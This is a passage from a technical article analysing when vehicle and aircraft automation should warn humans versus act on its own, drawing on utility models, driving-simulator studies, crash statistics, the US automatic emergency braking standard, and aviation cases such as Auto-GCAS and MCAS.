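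| Design | Cars that nobody controls, per 100 requests | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed handover | 0 | 0.98 |
| Request with a veto | 4 | −1.05 |
| Standard request | 10 | −4.10 |
| Short-notice request | 40 | −19.58 |

Inagaki and Sheridan proved that, under their assumptions, the designs always come in this order. The difference between the confirmed and standard designs is (b + c) × P(no response). The confirmed design is therefore better whenever some drivers fail to respond and an automatic attempt to reach safety is better than leaving the car uncontrolled, even if the attempt does not work well.

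They assume that the same share of drivers take over in both designs. Drivers who know that the car will stop safely by itself might become less willing to respond. In the example, though, the confirmed design would still have a utility of 0.8 even if no driver responded. The standard request could beat that only if fewer than about 0.4% of drivers failed to respond to it. The stronger, practical objection is that the car may request a takeover because a component has failed, in which case it needs enough other working equipment to stop safely.

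Inagaki (2018) argues in *6－4 SAE J3016 の自動運転レベル定義には不備がある* ("The SAE J3016 definitions of driving automation levels are flawed") that the standard's model of a takeover request is not rational. Inagaki and Sheridan propose either revising level 3 so that the automation keeps controlling the car if the driver does not respond, or adding a level between 3 and 4 that uses the standard's 2014 definition of "high automation". A car at the added level would ask the driver to take over but could reach a safer state if the driver did not, whereas a level 4 car under the 2016 version does not rely on the driver to respond.

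### Making the handover easier

A car could also slow down when it issues the request. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to give drivers more time and make them less likely to panic, so that more of them take over. Slowing down then improves the standard request and the request with a veto. With a confirmed handover, it changes the expected utility by:

(a − b) × the increase in P(takes over)

This is negative if the car would handle the emergency better than the driver. In that case, encouraging more drivers to take over makes the outcome worse. The formula leaves out the direct benefits of a lower speed, such as a less severe crash.

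Evidence on how long drivers need to regain control suggests that b could sometimes be greater than a. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which drivers took about 10 seconds to respond to a request and another 25 to 30 seconds to regain stable control. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 220 metres in the first 10 seconds and another 560 to 670 metres before the driver regains stable control. A study that recorded only whether drivers took over in time would count many of these handovers as successes.

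Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the car and driver could share control during this period instead of switching abruptly. The car would continue to apply some force to the steering wheel and gradually reduce it as the driver took over.

The wording of the request may also help. Matsuo and colleagues tested three versions with 45 people in a driving simulator, 15 in each group. The automated car could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres, and it issued a request 10 seconds before reaching either limit. One group heard only an instruction to take over. Another also heard the cause, such as thick fog. The third heard the cause and, after switching the automation back on, an explanation of the limit, for example that the car cannot recognise lanes and vehicles in fog that thick.

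Drivers who heard the cause and the explanation understood the car's limits better. When the car failed to issue a request, most of them took over on their own initiative, and they had fewer collisions than the other groups. The participants were all aged 22 to 28 and had never used automated driving, so older or more experienced drivers might respond differently.

The takeoff experiment seems to show the opposite, since pilots did better with an instruction than with the name of the fault. But "Go" and "Abort" specify the pilot's action, whereas "take over" leaves the driver to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on. A driver who hears "sharp curve" at least knows what to look for. Matsuo and colleagues also cite a study by Wright and colleagues in which drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than "take over control".

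All four of Inagaki and Sheridan's designs rely on the car to detect that it is reaching its limits. If it does not, it issues no takeover request and does not stop by itself, so safety depends on a driver who may not be watching the road.

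## Testing the predictions in driving simulators

The models predict that an automatic intervention will prevent at least as many accidents as a warning that detects danger equally well. Driving simulators are convenient for testing this because experimenters can stage the same danger for every driver and let some of them crash. Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and their colleagues at the University of Tsukuba ran most of the tests.

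### Ten drivers and two dangers

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested ten students who were regular drivers. They drove at about 80 km/h in the slower, left-hand lane of a simulated motorway. Every three seconds a voice asked them to add two single-digit numbers and answer aloud. The sums made it harder for the students to predict what the traffic would do, as a distraction would on a real road.

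Lane closures created the dangers. In the lane-change scenario, the driver's own lane closed ahead. As the driver prepared to move over, a faster car came up in the blind spot, which the driver could see only by looking carefully to the rear. In the braking scenario, the other lane closed, and a fast car cut in between the driver and a slower vehicle, then braked hard.

Drivers faced the dangers with no support, with an audible warning and with an automatic intervention. The intervention was hard protection by automatic steering in the lane-change scenario and automatic braking in the braking scenario. Each driver met each danger twice under each condition, which gives 20 runs for every combination of danger and condition.

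| Collisions in 20 runs | No support | Warning | Automatic intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Braking | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The braking results follow the predicted order. The automatic brakes also reached a significantly higher pressure than drivers did, whether or not the drivers were warned. The lane-change results show the opposite, as drivers crashed more often with hard protection than with a warning.

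Comparing the runs with and without support gives a rough estimate of the response probability r. The warning prevented 12 of the 13 lane-change collisions (r of about 0.92) and 5 of the 7 braking collisions (r of about 0.71). Hard protection prevented only 10 of the 13 lane-change collisions (77%), so blocking apparently did not always work here, contrary to the lane-change model's assumption.

Inagaki and Itoh do not explain the three collisions. The system stepped in only after the driver had begun to steer and the cars were already close, so it may sometimes have acted too late. Or drivers may have kept turning the wheel while it had no effect, and the car swerved when they got control back. Muslim and Itoh later added forces to the steering wheel partly to prevent sudden movements of this kind.

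The reversal could also be due to chance. If four collisions fell at random among the 40 supported lane changes, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur about 60% of the time. The two-to-nil split in the braking scenario would occur by chance about half the time. The experiment would have needed about 140 runs with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 5% and 15%.

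Twenty runs were enough to show that both kinds of support significantly reduced collisions in the lane-change scenario. In the braking scenario, only automatic braking did. These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of support, because everyone drove without it first and had therefore already encountered the hidden car. The order of the other two conditions was balanced between drivers.

The students also rated the support on ten-point scales. They rated the warning and the intervention as about equally effective in both scenarios, but found automatic steering significantly less acceptable than the warning. There was no such difference for braking. This fits Inagaki's view that people mainly object to being blocked.

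### Drivers who misread a correct signal

The researchers next tried soft protection, which made the steering wheel heavier. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared it with a warning when drivers had too little information or time. Itoh gives collision counts from a 2007 version of the work, with ten runs for each combination.

| Other vehicles | No support | Warning | Soft protection |
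|---|---|---|---|
| One in the blind spot | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| One that is hard to see | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in the blind spot, another visible in the mirror | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One in the blind spot, another visible but far away | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Drivers had 18 collisions in total without support, 4 with a warning and 2 with soft protection. The difference between 4 and 2 means little, but the two kinds of support failed in different situations.

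All four collisions with a warning happened when the only other vehicle was in the blind spot. A driver who checked the mirror would have seen an empty lane and may have concluded that the alarm was false. Soft protection prevented all ten collisions in the same situation, perhaps because a heavy steering wheel is harder to dismiss than a sound. The sample is again small, and a difference of four collisions to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

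Both collisions with soft protection happened when a second vehicle was visible in the mirror. Itoh therefore suggested that a driver wrongly attributed the heavy steering to that vehicle. If the visible vehicle is far away, pushing through the resistance seems safe.

Drivers can misread a warning in the same way. In an example from Inagaki (2018), a driver is warned not to change lanes because of a car in the blind spot, but sees a different car far behind and decides there is still room. Inagaki writes that such drivers disregard the warning because of a "reasonable" but wrong interpretation. An alarm that identified the vehicle might help them, but a louder one would not. Itoh describes a side mirror that turns to show the blind spot. It helped drivers recognise the hidden vehicle, though nobody had yet tested whether it stopped them from misreading the support.

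These counts suggest that whether a warning or soft protection works better depends on what the driver can see, so a single value of r for each design may be too simple.

### Hard protection against soft protection

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared all three designs in a simulator, again with a vehicle in the blind spot. In agreement with the model, hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, and soft protection did about as well as the warning.

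Muslim and Itoh got a clearer result in a later experiment, described in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*. They divided 40 drivers into four groups of ten. Each driver faced four dangers while overtaking: a car partly visible through the front window, a car partly visible in the mirror, a car in the blind spot, and a car approaching fast from behind.

| Support | Collisions in 40 dangerous lane changes |
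|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Heavier steering wheel and an alert | 10 |
| Adaptive | 5 |
| Automatic steering | 0 |

The adaptive system took over the steering only when the other car was in the blind spot. For other dangers, it made the wheel heavier by an amount that depended on the other car's position. Compared with no support, the heavier wheel prevented 63% of collisions, the adaptive system 81% and automatic steering all of them. Drivers trusted the adaptive system more than automatic steering, although it prevented fewer collisions.

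### Dangers the machine could not detect

In that experiment, the systems could detect every danger. *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) describes in detail an earlier experiment in the same series, which also included dangers the systems could not detect. (Alzamili publishes as Husam Muslim.) Half of the 48 drivers in the earlier experiment had a steering wheel that became heavier, and half had automatic steering.

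Each driver met four dangers. In two, a car was in the blind spot, where the system could detect it. In the third, a car approached from behind at 100 km/h, and the driver could see it in the mirror but the system could not detect it. In the fourth, a motorcycle in the blind spot triggered the support, and then the slow car ahead suddenly stopped. The system could not detect the stopped car, and it was almost impossible to avoid it by braking alone, so the driver had to steer. The fourth danger resembles Inagaki's petrol tanker example, in which hard protection blocks the only escape.

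| Collisions in 48 dangerous events | Heavier wheel | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|
| System could detect the danger: with a vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| System could detect the danger: with the car ahead | 1 | 3 |
| System could not detect the danger: with a vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| System could not detect the danger: with the car ahead | 9 | 20 |

When the system could detect the danger, automatic steering prevented every side collision. But after it cancelled the lane change, drivers still had to brake for the slow car ahead, and three hit that car. Drivers with automatic steering were significantly slower to brake than those with a heavier wheel. Alzamili suggests that the automatic action distracted them, because turning the wheel no longer changed the car's direction.

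When the danger was beyond the system's abilities, automatic steering led to more than twice as many collisions with the car ahead. Across all the events, drivers had 43 collisions with automatic steering and 39 with the heavier wheel.

These totals do not show that the heavier wheel is safer on real roads, because Alzamili deliberately made half the dangers undetectable. If every collision counts equally, the figures imply that automatic steering is better when fewer than one in three dangerous events is beyond the system's abilities. The earlier illustrative calculation for the tanker gave a limit of one in six. Both limits are rough, but a designer could compare them with accident records.

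### Why drivers accepted hard protection in some studies and not in others

The ten students in the 2006 study disliked having their steering blocked, and Itoh also reports that drivers found hard protection difficult to accept even though it could prevent crashes. But Itoh and Inagaki found in 2012 that hard protection was as acceptable as soft protection or a warning. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

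Surprise is one reason drivers may not accept an intervention. The 2006 system operated at level 7 on the ten-level scale, so it acted before informing the driver. In a second paper from that year, *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) report that drivers did not always appreciate an intervention whose purpose they did not understand, even though it greatly reduced accidents. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) found that drivers accepted machine-initiated interventions as long as the automation could not surprise them. This suggests that drivers would accept hard protection more readily if the car announced it, as at level 6.5. Alzamili's automatic steering sounded a tone just before it took over.

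The benefit to the driver may matter too. In 2006, hard protection prevented no more collisions than a warning, and drivers rated the two as equally effective, so it took over the steering without benefiting them. In 2012, hard protection worked better than the alternatives.

Alzamili's results support this explanation. Drivers accepted automatic steering more than the heavier wheel when the system could detect the danger, but less when it could not. The machine took the same amount of authority in both cases, so drivers were not simply objecting to the loss of control.

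The driving task may also have contributed. A driver who cannot leave a lane that is about to close has to slow down or stop, which is probably more annoying than waiting behind a slower car. Or the 2012 study may have been too small to detect a difference. To separate these explanations, researchers could test hard and soft protection with and without an announcement, using the same drivers and the same danger.

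### A month of practice

In most of these experiments, drivers completed all their sessions in a single day. Muslim and Itoh instead tested 42 drivers once a week for four weeks. The drivers had no support in the first session, then used an adaptive system similar to the one in the 40-driver experiment for the other three. Each driver met the same four types of danger in every session, for a weekly total of 168 dangerous manoeuvres across all drivers.

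| Session | Preparation | Crashes | Near-crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no support | Practice drives | 77 | 42 |
| 2, adaptive system | Two-page description | 26 | 54 |
| 3, adaptive system | 30 minutes of training with slides | 8 | 30 |
| 4, adaptive system | 30 minutes of practical training | 0 | 21 |

A crash here means that the cars came within one second of colliding, because the simulator could not measure contact exactly. A near-crash means that they came within one to two seconds of colliding.

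Crashes fell from 26 to none between the second and fourth sessions, although the system stayed the same. Drivers seem to have resisted it at first. During dangerous manoeuvres, they turned the wheel by up to 0.18 radians (about 10 degrees) on average in the second session, compared with 0.10 without support and 0.04 in the fourth session.

Even here, automatic steering did not prevent all crashes and near-crashes. When the other car was in the blind spot and the system took over the steering, 9 of the 42 drivers still crashed in the second session, and 18 had near-crashes in the fourth. Muslim and Itoh attribute this to drivers still controlling the speed. A model of hard protection therefore needs a term for the chance that the intervention succeeds, like e in the braking model.

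It is unclear how much of the improvement came from training. All the drivers did the sessions in the same order and met the same types of danger each week, so some of the improvement must have come from practice. A driver who meets such a danger once in several years might respond more like the drivers did in the second session, or worse.

Trust and acceptance also changed over the month. Both were low after the second session, rose in the third and fell slightly in the fourth, when ratings also varied less between drivers. Ratings from a single day may therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with the support. The ratings in this experiment may also be too high, because drivers could not see or feel a collision, so someone who crashed despite the support could have rated it without knowing that it had failed.

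### What perfect detection leaves untested

All the collision counts come from situations where the danger was real, so they test only the models' probability of preventing an accident. They do not measure how drivers react when the machine blocks a safe lane change or brakes on a clear road. Drivers might be much less willing to accept hard protection after it had blocked a few safe lane changes. Muslim and Itoh note that drivers in all three of their experiments assumed the systems were completely reliable.

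Danger was also far too common. In Alzamili's first experiment, 4 of each driver's 24 lane changes were dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the earlier base-rate example. Drivers who meet a real danger every few minutes have good reason to believe an alarm, so these experiments probably overestimate r.

Alzamili's systems waited until the driver had turned the wheel by 0.033 radians, or about 2 degrees, towards a nearby vehicle, which made intent easier to infer than it would be for a system that has to act early. The collision counts therefore do not measure how well a system that relied on mirror glances would prevent collisions.

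Experiments that do include detection errors suggest that these errors affect how drivers respond. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers’ Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and slowed their braking, while missing alarms delayed their recognition of danger.

Errors can even change which design is best. Itoh describes a comparison of two collision alarms for distracted drivers. One used a standard formula for stopping distance and sounded early, while the other sounded when each driver usually braked. When the car ahead braked at 0.65 g, there were 10 collisions in 200 runs without an alarm, 3 with the personalised alarm and none with the early one.

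The early alarm looks better, but it seems to have changed how people drove. Itoh suggests they began to brake when they heard the alarm instead of when the traffic looked dangerous. In a 2005 experiment Itoh cites, some drivers made this change after experiencing early alarms, and braking was significantly delayed when the alarm failed to sound.

Suppose that when the alarm missed a hard stop, 30% of drivers who had come to depend on the early alarm would crash, while 5% of those with the personalised alarm would, the same share as crashed without any alarm. If both alarms missed the same share of hard stops, the early alarm would lead to more collisions overall once that share exceeded about 6%.

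## Checking the models against systems in use

Police have now recorded enough crashes to compare warnings with automatic braking on real roads, where danger is rarer than in a simulator and sensors are sometimes wrong. Aviation has a longer record of using both warnings and automatic intervention.

### A forecast from reconstructed accidents

In 2009, when few cars could brake by themselves, *New Approach of Accident Benefit Analysis for Rear End Collision Avoidance* forecast how many crashes automatic braking systems would prevent. Georgi, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote it while working for Bosch, which was introducing these systems. From 9,323 reconstructed German accidents with injuries, they selected 1,103 that a forward-looking system might have influenced. The driver had not braked at all in 31% of these, had braked too late or too lightly in 49%, and had braked as hard as possible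 but late in 20%.

They then recalculated each accident as if the car had carried one of three systems:

- A warning, consisting of a sound and then a short jerk of the brakes, prevented 38% of the accidents.
- A warning plus extra braking force once the driver pressed the pedal prevented 55%.
- A system that also braked by itself if the driver did nothing prevented 72%.

The calculation assumed that 50% of drivers respond to the sound, 40% respond only to the jerk and 10% respond to neither. It also assumed a "realistic" driver with average reactions. With a warning, a driver who took 2 seconds to react and braked lightly would avoid 1% of the accidents, while one who reacted in 0.7 seconds and braked hard would avoid 74%. With automatic braking, the gap between these two drivers shrank to 21 percentage points. Inagaki and Sheridan's equations imply the same pattern, because the response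 probability r appears only in the expression for a warning.

Inagaki and Sheridan's models include no equivalent of the second system, in which the driver decides whether to brake and the machine decides how hard. This system helps drivers who brake too gently, a case their braking model leaves out. Georgi and colleagues expected the system to offer the best value, partly because a car that braked by itself would expose its maker to more liability.

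The forecast does not cover false alarms, since every case in the sample ended in a crash. It also depends heavily on how drivers are assumed to react. UDV, the German insurers' research group, calculated in *Accident prevention potential of collision warning systems and emergency braking systems* that automatic braking could in theory prevent 17.8% of all serious car accidents, then cut the figure to 12% to allow for drivers reacting inappropriately.

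### What police records show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made the first large comparison from American police reports. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared cars with an optional system to cars of the same models without it, using crashes in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert* (Cicchino, 2018) repeated the comparison for General Motors cars. The table shows how much each system reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead. The cars with automatic braking also gave a warning first.

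| Reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by Georgi and colleagues | 38% | 72% |
| Several manufacturers, all crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Several manufacturers, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| General Motors, all crashes | 17% | 43% |
| General Motors, crashes with injuries | 30% | 64% |

Automatic braking did better than a warning in every row, as the model predicts, but the figures are less certain than they look. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), the estimate for automatic braking rose from about 40% to 50% after another manufacturer supplied information and some states added a year of crash data.

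For all crashes, both 2017 results are about 70% of the forecast. The model would produce the same proportional shortfall for both systems if the cars sometimes failed to detect the danger, or if drivers had switched the systems off, because the probability of detection multiplies both expressions. But the forecast was for accidents with injuries, and for those the shortfalls differ. The warning achieved about half of its forecast and automatic braking more than three quarters. Drivers may have responded to warnings less often than Bosch expected.

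The field results also limit r. A car that warns and then brakes can prevent a crash only if it detects the danger, so if such cars prevent 50% of crashes, the detection probability D is at least 0.5. Warnings alone prevent 27% of crashes, so D × r is 0.27 and r is at most 0.54. If D were 0.9, r would be 0.30, and late braking would prevent a crash for about 37% of the drivers who did not respond to the warning. These estimates assume that cars with and without automatic braking detect danger equally well.

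Drivers therefore seem to respond less often than the 0.7 assumed in the earlier examples, and the brakes also succeed less often than assumed. These two errors partly cancel. In practice, adding automatic braking to a warning prevented another 23 crashes per 100, compared with 28 in the example behind the break-even rule.

Cicchino also studied a system that braked without warning the driver but worked only at speeds up to 19 mph. It reduced front-to-rear crashes by 43%, more than warnings did across all speeds. Comparing this system with one that only warns is a closer test of Inagaki and Sheridan's two designs than studying a car that both warns and brakes, although the two systems were in different manufacturers' cars.

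### Separating the system from the driver

People who pay extra for a safety system may already be more careful than those who don't. Comparing cars of the same model removes differences between car models but not between buyers. Cicchino's 2017 study used crash rates per insured vehicle year, so a group that drove more miles would also appear more dangerous.

A second method, quasi-induced exposure, estimates how much a group of cars is driven from how often other vehicles run into them. Suppose other vehicles run into cars without automatic braking 100 times, and those cars run into other vehicles 100 times. Cars with automatic braking are driven more, so other vehicles run into them 120 times. If automatic braking made no difference, these cars should also have run into other vehicles 120 times. If they did so only 60 times, the estimated reduction in such crashes is 50%.

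*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), the newest large study, uses this method. PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and NHTSA, matched the equipment records of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 to police reports from 16 states. It found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1% (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). The reduction rose from 45.5% for the oldest model years to 51.6% for the newest. It was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries, but only 41.8% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers.

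The narrow interval accounts only for random variation. Being hit from behind indicates how much someone drives in traffic, but not how carefully. If drivers who have the system usually keep longer gaps, they would run into fewer vehicles even without it, and the estimate would include that difference as an effect of the brakes. PARTS adjusts for recorded factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, distraction, weather and speed limit, but police reports do not record how closely people usually follow.

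Nearly all new cars now have automatic braking, so few without it are left for comparison, and new cars crash less often for other reasons too. PARTS therefore subtracts an adjustment from its estimates for model years 2020 and later. Its data also show only whether the factory installed the system, so the estimates include cars whose drivers had switched it off. They understate the system's effect when it is on, though they may be more useful to a regulator than an estimate for active systems alone.

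PARTS could not estimate the effect of forward collision warnings separately, because every car in its data with automatic braking also had a warning, and few newer models had a warning alone. The comparison between warning and action therefore still depends on data from older cars. Lane systems allow a more recent comparison. Cars that only warned drivers who were drifting out of their lane had 2% fewer run-off-road crashes, which could be due to chance, while cars that also steered back had 5.3% fewer. This is the predicted order, but the confidence intervals overlap, and PARTS notes that drivers use lane keeping less than the other systems.

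Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced crashes by only 8.5%. A system can prevent half of one kind of crash and less than a tenth of another, so a designer cannot use the probability of detecting a car as the probability of detecting a pedestrian.

### Cars that other drivers hit from behind

Cicchino also counted how often other drivers hit these cars from behind, which is the main danger of a false emergency stop. They hit cars with only a warning 13% less often than they hit the same models without one, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking 20% more often.

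Suppose a group of cars with neither system would run into others 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. With a warning alone, the figures become 73 and 87, a total of 160. With automatic braking as well, they become 50 and 120, a total of 170, so the warning alone does slightly better by this count.

Some of the extra collisions may come from correct stops rather than false ones. A car that correctly brakes hard and stops just short of the vehicle ahead leaves the driver behind very little room, but Inagaki and Sheridan's model counts this as an accident prevented. It is hard to see why a warning would protect a car from being hit, unless warned drivers brake earlier and more gently. The 13% may reflect some difference between the drivers, and if so, the 20% may too.

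Such an increase would also distort quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much cars are driven from how often they are hit from behind. If automatic braking halved how often a car hit others per mile but made others hit it 20% more often, the method would report a 58% reduction. PARTS has checked for this distortion by using the mileage of individual vehicles. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports a reduction of 50% from the mileage data and 48% from the crash-based methods. This suggests that other drivers do not hit these newer cars noticeably more often per mile, and it is the best evidence so far that false stops do not cancel much of the benefit.

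Complaints to NHTSA also suggest that adding automatic braking to a warning prevents more crashes than it causes in cars. In 2019 police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The US has roughly 250 million such vehicles on its roads, so that is about 9 crashes a year per 1,000 vehicles. If adding automatic braking to a warning prevents another 23% of them, it prevents about 2 crashes a year per 1,000 cars, or about 6,000 a year among the nearly three million cars in NHTSA's Honda inquiry. Even if all 47 crashes that may be related to false braking in those cars had happened in one year, the harm would equal the benefit only if owners reported fewer than 1 in 100 such crashes.

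In *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems*, Teoh (2021) used fleet records and video to compare heavy trucks on US motorways. Rear-end crashes fell by 44% with a warning and 41% with automatic braking, so braking had no visible advantage. Professional drivers may respond to warnings more reliably than other drivers, or the trucks' brakes may have come on too late to do more than reduce the speed of impact.

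A false stop is also worse in a truck than in a car. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose truck braked for no reason on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly crashed into the median. Land Line reported that NHTSA's inquiry into false braking in Freightliner trucks, which began in May 2023, was still open in November 2026. Because automatic braking in trucks adds little benefit over a warning and each mistake does more harm, it needs a much lower false alarm rate than in cars.

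### What the US braking standard tests

US law now sets minimum standards for both kinds of error. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires a staged design in which the car warns the driver and then brakes by itself. Both functions must work from 10 to 145 km/h when the car is approaching another vehicle, and up to 73 km/h when it is approaching a pedestrian.

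In the tests, the car must avoid all contact. In some, nobody touches the brake pedal and the car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h, the highest speed from which the standard requires it to prevent a collision by itself. In others, at up to 100 km/h, the tester presses the pedal one second after the warning, and the car may add braking force. That reaction is fairly quick, half a second faster than in Jones's calculations.

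The rule also limits false braking, which it checks with two tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind road crews use to cover trenches, which a radar can mistake for an obstacle. In the other, as 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes, it passes between two vehicles outside its path. The car fails if it brakes by itself and adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. The rule sets no similar limit on false warnings, which fits the models' assumption that false braking does more harm than a false warning.

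These tests can catch a car that reliably misreads a steel plate, but they cannot measure P("U"|S), the false alarm probability. Even if a car passed ten runs without braking, its true rate of false braking in that situation could be as high as 26%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to steel plates. The tests do not include guardrails on bends or shadows under bridges, both of which truckers say trigger their brakes. They also allow some phantom braking, since a car that slowed at just under the 0.25 g limit for two seconds would lose about 11 mph and still pass.

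The rule bars manufacturers from giving ordinary drivers an off switch, with narrow exceptions for uses such as towing. The system should therefore be working in a larger share of dangerous situations. But drivers also can't turn it off if their car keeps braking when there is no danger, so a high false alarm rate would do more harm than it does now.

NHTSA expected its automatic emergency braking standard to save at least 362 lives and to prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Manufacturers objected, and the agency made small corrections but rejected their other requests in Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the industry's trade association sued in January 2025 and that the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed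 the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed a two-year extension of its automatic emergency braking mandate, which would give large manufacturers until September 2031 to comply. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in early tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. A regulator would need these data to apply the break-even rule.

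Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that safety groups called the delay unnecessary. Its effect may be smaller than the dispute suggests, because almost all new light vehicles already have automatic braking under a voluntary agreement. IIHS rates more than 77% of the 2026 models it has tested as acceptable or good at avoiding other vehicles at speeds of 31 to 43 mph. The delay postpones the requirement to avoid crashes at higher speeds and to detect pedestrians in the dark, when 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur.

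### Terrain warnings and automatic recovery

Terrain warnings leave the recovery to an airliner's pilots, who may disbelieve a correct warning. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia was heading for Mount Salak in cloud. The terrain warning sounded, and the captain switched it off, apparently thinking that the system's map was wrong. The aircraft hit the mountain, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found in a simulation that the crew could have avoided the crash by turning or climbing within 24 seconds of the first warning. In the model's terms, the state was (U, NA), the machine classified it correctly and in time, and the response failed at the step where the pilot has to believe the alarm.

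The US Air Force went further with its F-16 fighters, many of which have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System since 2014. Inagaki had already placed this kind of system at level 6. The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. As the margin between them shrinks, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other. The system takes over only if the arrowheads meet, and returns control to the pilot after the recovery.

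The F-16 system's designers ranked their aims in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that acted early would interrupt them constantly, and they would switch it off. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when a recovery can still work, and the pilot can override the recovery. The Volvo prototype also waited, to avoid faulty interventions, but the delay does less harm in the F-16 because a late recovery can still prevent the crash.

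In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. The aircraft rolled over and dived faster than sound while the instructor, in another F-16, shouted over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. For an unconscious pilot r is zero, so no better warning could have helped. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and eleven pilots. Each save is a judgment that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt when the pilot has passed out in a dive.

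### How pilots respond to collision advisories

Radar data allow r to be measured directly for airliners' collision avoidance systems, because they show what each aircraft did after the instruction. Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that in the airspace around Boston, about 13% of pilots responded within the expected five seconds and reached the vertical speed that the system assumes. Roughly a quarter moved in the direction opposite to the instruction. The rest moved the right way, but later or less firmly than the system assumes.

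So r could be 0.13 or about 0.75, depending on what counts as a response. The higher figure is probably closer to the share of responses that would prevent a collision, because the system leaves a margin and a slow climb often creates enough distance. Some of the pilots who went the other way may also have seen the other aircraft and judged correctly that there was no danger, though they may have been looking at the wrong aircraft.

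One crew's wrong response can also defeat the other crew's correct one. Over Überlingen in Germany in July 2002, the system told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb and the crew of a cargo aircraft to descend. The cargo crew obeyed, but the Russian crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The braking model has one driver and one r, whereas this manoeuvre worked only if both crews complied. If each crew complied independently with probability 0.75, both would comply 56% of the time.

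Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that follows these instructions automatically, while the pilot watches and can disconnect it. This turns the warning into an automatic intervention and removes most of the delay. Intervention is easier to justify here than for braking, because an unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm.

### Automatic action on a false reading

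The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow, which can cause a stall. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In October 2018 that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than twenty times, until the aircraft dived into the sea. In March 2019 a false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two accidents killed 346 people.

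In the model's terms, this was inappropriate support by action, because the machine classified the situation as "U" although there was no danger of a stall until it acted. Airliners in normal service almost never reach the condition that MCAS was meant to correct, so even a rare sensor fault could account for most of its interventions. The error also persisted because each new activation relied on the same faulty sensor, so checking again could not reveal the mistake, as with the misaligned truck radar.

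Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted nose-down movement and counter it within seconds. This is also an assumption about response probability, but for pilots correcting the machine's error instead of their own. US accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not properly considered how many other alerts the same fault would set off. Boeing had also not described MCAS in the manuals that airline pilots used. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, but at high speed they could not raise the nose by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS acted again.

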